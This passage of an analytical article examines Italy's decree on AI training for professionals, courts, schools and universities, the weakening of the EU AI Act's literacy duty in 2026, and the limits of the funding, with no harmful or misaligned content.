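This is close to Mattarella's "preparation". The plan for courts is especially sensible because it adjusts training to a person's job and the system's risk, and links that training to the oversight the EU AI Act requires for high-risk AI. An archivist who uses AI to search old files needs less training than an official who uses it to help decide cases.

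The duties are uneven, though. The professions have to provide training, universities are to "promote" it in ways that suit each course, and regions may extend it to vocational students. The government notes that Tuscany, Puglia, Friuli-Venezia Giulia, Calabria and Sardinia have already passed their own laws on this, and hopes that other regions will follow. Until they do, vocational students' chances of learning about AI will depend partly on where they live.

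The draft also allowed for higher professional fees when someone uses a riskier AI system. The government reasoned that such systems require extra skills, more checking and more responsibility from the professional. This is almost the same as Mattarella's claim that governing AI takes greater ability. However, clients may pay more for work that AI made quicker. The increase is only a possibility, and the ministries have a year to work out the details.

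Another article requires a person with real authority to take the final decision on hiring, discipline and dismissal, and makes a dismissal decided by an AI system alone void. The government explained that the manager may depart from the system's output if necessary, "providing adequate reasons". That could encourage automation bias, because a busy manager who agrees with the system may have less to write than one who overrules it, unless the worker uses the right to ask for an explanation. Requiring reasons in both cases would remove the incentive to agree.

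### What happened to the EU's literacy duty

Italian employers also have a duty under Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. The article originally required organisations that make or use AI systems to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. AI literacy means knowing enough about AI's uses, limits and risks to use it in an informed way.

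In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to take this duty off companies and have governments encourage training instead. Parliament and the member states did not accept the proposal. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and the amended Act took effect on 27 July.

The duty remains in a weaker form. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform AI Campus, explains that organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. AI Campus welcomes the change as pragmatic. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, also treats the new article as a continuing obligation.

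The practical difference is probably modest. The old duty required only an organisation's best efforts, and nobody had defined "sufficient". But it did direct attention to what employees knew after training. Suppose a hospital gives its staff a one-hour online talk, and half of them can't afterwards say when the program tends to fail. A regulator could have asked under the old wording whether their knowledge was sufficient. The new wording gives the hospital a better case that it met its duty by providing the talk.

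When the Italian government sent its draft to Parliament on 3 July, it justified compulsory training for the professions partly on the grounds that Article 4 required AI literacy of staff who work with AI. Three weeks later, that article was softened. The Italian plan does not depend on it, because Law 132 separately required the government to provide for such training. Italy's rule is also more specific than the European one because it sets a minimum number of hours. But the hours only measure attendance, and a lawyer can complete them all without learning much.

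### Schools

The education ministry's August 2025 guidelines on AI in schools remain in force until the minister makes the new rules for training. They allow schools to introduce AI for teaching and administration while keeping teachers in charge of both.

The ministry had begun a two-year trial of AI assistants in the autumn of 2024, in 15 classes in Lombardy, Tuscany, Lazio and Calabria. It planned for INVALSI, the national institute that tests pupils, to assess the results. Two years is far better than the few weeks that most experiments last, but 15 classes is very few. The Turkish experiment with ordinary and tutoring chatbots used about fifty, and assigned them at random. If the Italian pupils do well, it may simply be because their teachers are unusually keen.

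Since September 2025, Italy has also banned upper secondary pupils from using phones during the school day, as it already did for younger children. The ban makes it easier for teachers to set work that pupils have to do themselves, which the experiments suggest protects learning, but it has no effect on homework.

The new decree goes further by making AI part of the curriculum. The national guidelines for the *licei*, the more academic upper secondary schools, date from 2010, long before generative AI. Under the July draft, the revised guidelines will treat AI as both a subject and a teaching aid. These aims can conflict. A pupil can learn how a chatbot produces a false quotation without using one to write an essay, and it may be better for beginners to learn about AI in this way before they use it for their work.

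Most of this depends on teachers, and the policy's best-known figure is the €100 million for training them, which Italpress put in the headline of *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026). The education minister, Giuseppe Valditara, called the funding a promise kept, according to *Scuola e Intelligenza Artificiale*, from the education news site La Tecnica della Scuola.

The draft is less impressive than the headline. It allowed spending of up to €100 million from an existing national schools programme for 2021 to 2027. That amount appeared in an article on the "educational emergency" of social media and AI, which described training mainly about social media and digital platforms. The next article, on training teachers in AI itself, gave no amount. Teachers will probably learn something about AI from the social media training, but helping a 12-year-old who can't put down TikTok takes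 different skills from noticing that a student used a chatbot to avoid thinking through an essay.

Italy has roughly 900,000 state-school teachers, so the full amount would come to about €110 each, which might pay for a short group course. The programme's rules also limit how much can go to each part of the country. Such programmes usually favour poorer regions, which would at least direct more of the money to the South, as Forlani wanted.

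In November 2025 the ministry had already set aside another €100 million, from Italy's share of the EU's recovery fund, to train school staff in AI. Italy has therefore provided AI training for teachers, but counting certificates will not show whether the courses changed what happens in lessons.

### Universities

The draft specified what university students should be able to do and left the content to each university. Students should understand the technology, use it with an awareness of the law, and interpret its predictions, recommendations and decisions correctly. The government suggested workshops that bring together students from different subjects. A medical student and a computer science student examining the same diagnostic program would probably each notice faults that the other missed.

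Professors would get career credit for helping to train the public or the professions. This incentive is cheap, and it is useful because academics otherwise gain more from writing another paper.

The draft also provided for annual checks on whether universities had really added AI to their courses, with part of their funding linked to the results. Many training policies get less follow-up than this. The value of the checks will depend on the indicators, which the ministry has to choose after consulting the national agency that evaluates universities. For example, if the ministry counts courses with "AI" in the description, universities will add the term without necessarily changing what they teach.

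None of this dealt with examinations, where universities have considerable freedom. Many Italian professors still examine students orally, and this old custom has become more useful. A student whose chatbot wrote her essay on contract law has to explain it to an examiner, who can ask what happens if the facts change. But oral exams take a lot of staff time, and in large courses lecturers often replace them with written tests. If they do that to save money, they should at least supervise the tests.

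### Can training be free?

The government argues that rules and training belong together. In its press release of 10 June, which the builders' association ANCE reproduced in *Consiglio dei ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), it promised widespread skills through training that starts at school and continues in each sector. It also presented Italy as the first country in Europe with a comprehensive national framework on AI. That claim is fair enough for legislation, but it is little evidence of skills.

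Critics say that the framework lacks money. Opposition parties made this complaint about Law 132 before voting against it, and the decree gives them further grounds for it, because the July draft ended with a clause ruling out new costs to the public finances. Schools may form local committees to guide the use of AI and protect pupils' data, but the members receive no pay and cannot claim expenses. By contrast, Law 132 authorises up to €1 billion of state-backed investment in AI, cybersecurity and telecommunications companies, according to the OECD database entry *Italy AI Law 132/2025* (2026). The two are not directly comparable, because the state may recover its investment, but the difference shows that it is much easier to find money for companies than for courses.

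The government can reasonably defend its no-cost rule for some groups. Doctors and lawyers already have to attend courses throughout their careers, and those courses are already paid for, so replacing a few hours on another subject with a few on AI costs little. This is much less true of adult education centres, which would have to find teachers and attract people who may not have been in a classroom for thirty years. Those people have the lowest scores in the OECD survey, so the rule is likely to do the most harm to those who most need the training.

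The rule also applies to the authorities that will supervise AI. The National Cybersecurity Agency becomes the main market regulator and can employ up to 669 people in 2026 for all its work, while the Agency for Digital Italy has to reassign existing staff. The draft let both agencies borrow university researchers for up to three years. This could bring in expertise quickly, but the agencies would have to learn enough from the researchers before they leave.

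Another complaint is about haste. The minister for relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, asked committees to start on the draft urgently, before four outside opinions had arrived. The data protection authority adopted one of these on 14 July (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026). Ciriani argued that schools, hospitals and courts needed the rules soon, and he had a point, given how quickly firms were adopting AI.

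In Venice, Mattarella told Europe to move from principles to practice, and Italy has partly done so. Its rules on judges, professionals and minors have applied since October 2025. The newer training duties are law, but under the draft's timetable the professions have until April 2027 to rewrite their regulations, so useful evidence on the training courses is perhaps a year or two away at the earliest.

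Italy could find out sooner whether its pupils' own abilities are declining, because INVALSI tests pupils every year in Italian and mathematics, at several ages and without AI. A fall in the scores would not prove that chatbots were responsible. To learn more, schools would need to ask pupils how they study, but adding a few questions to the existing test would cost very little.
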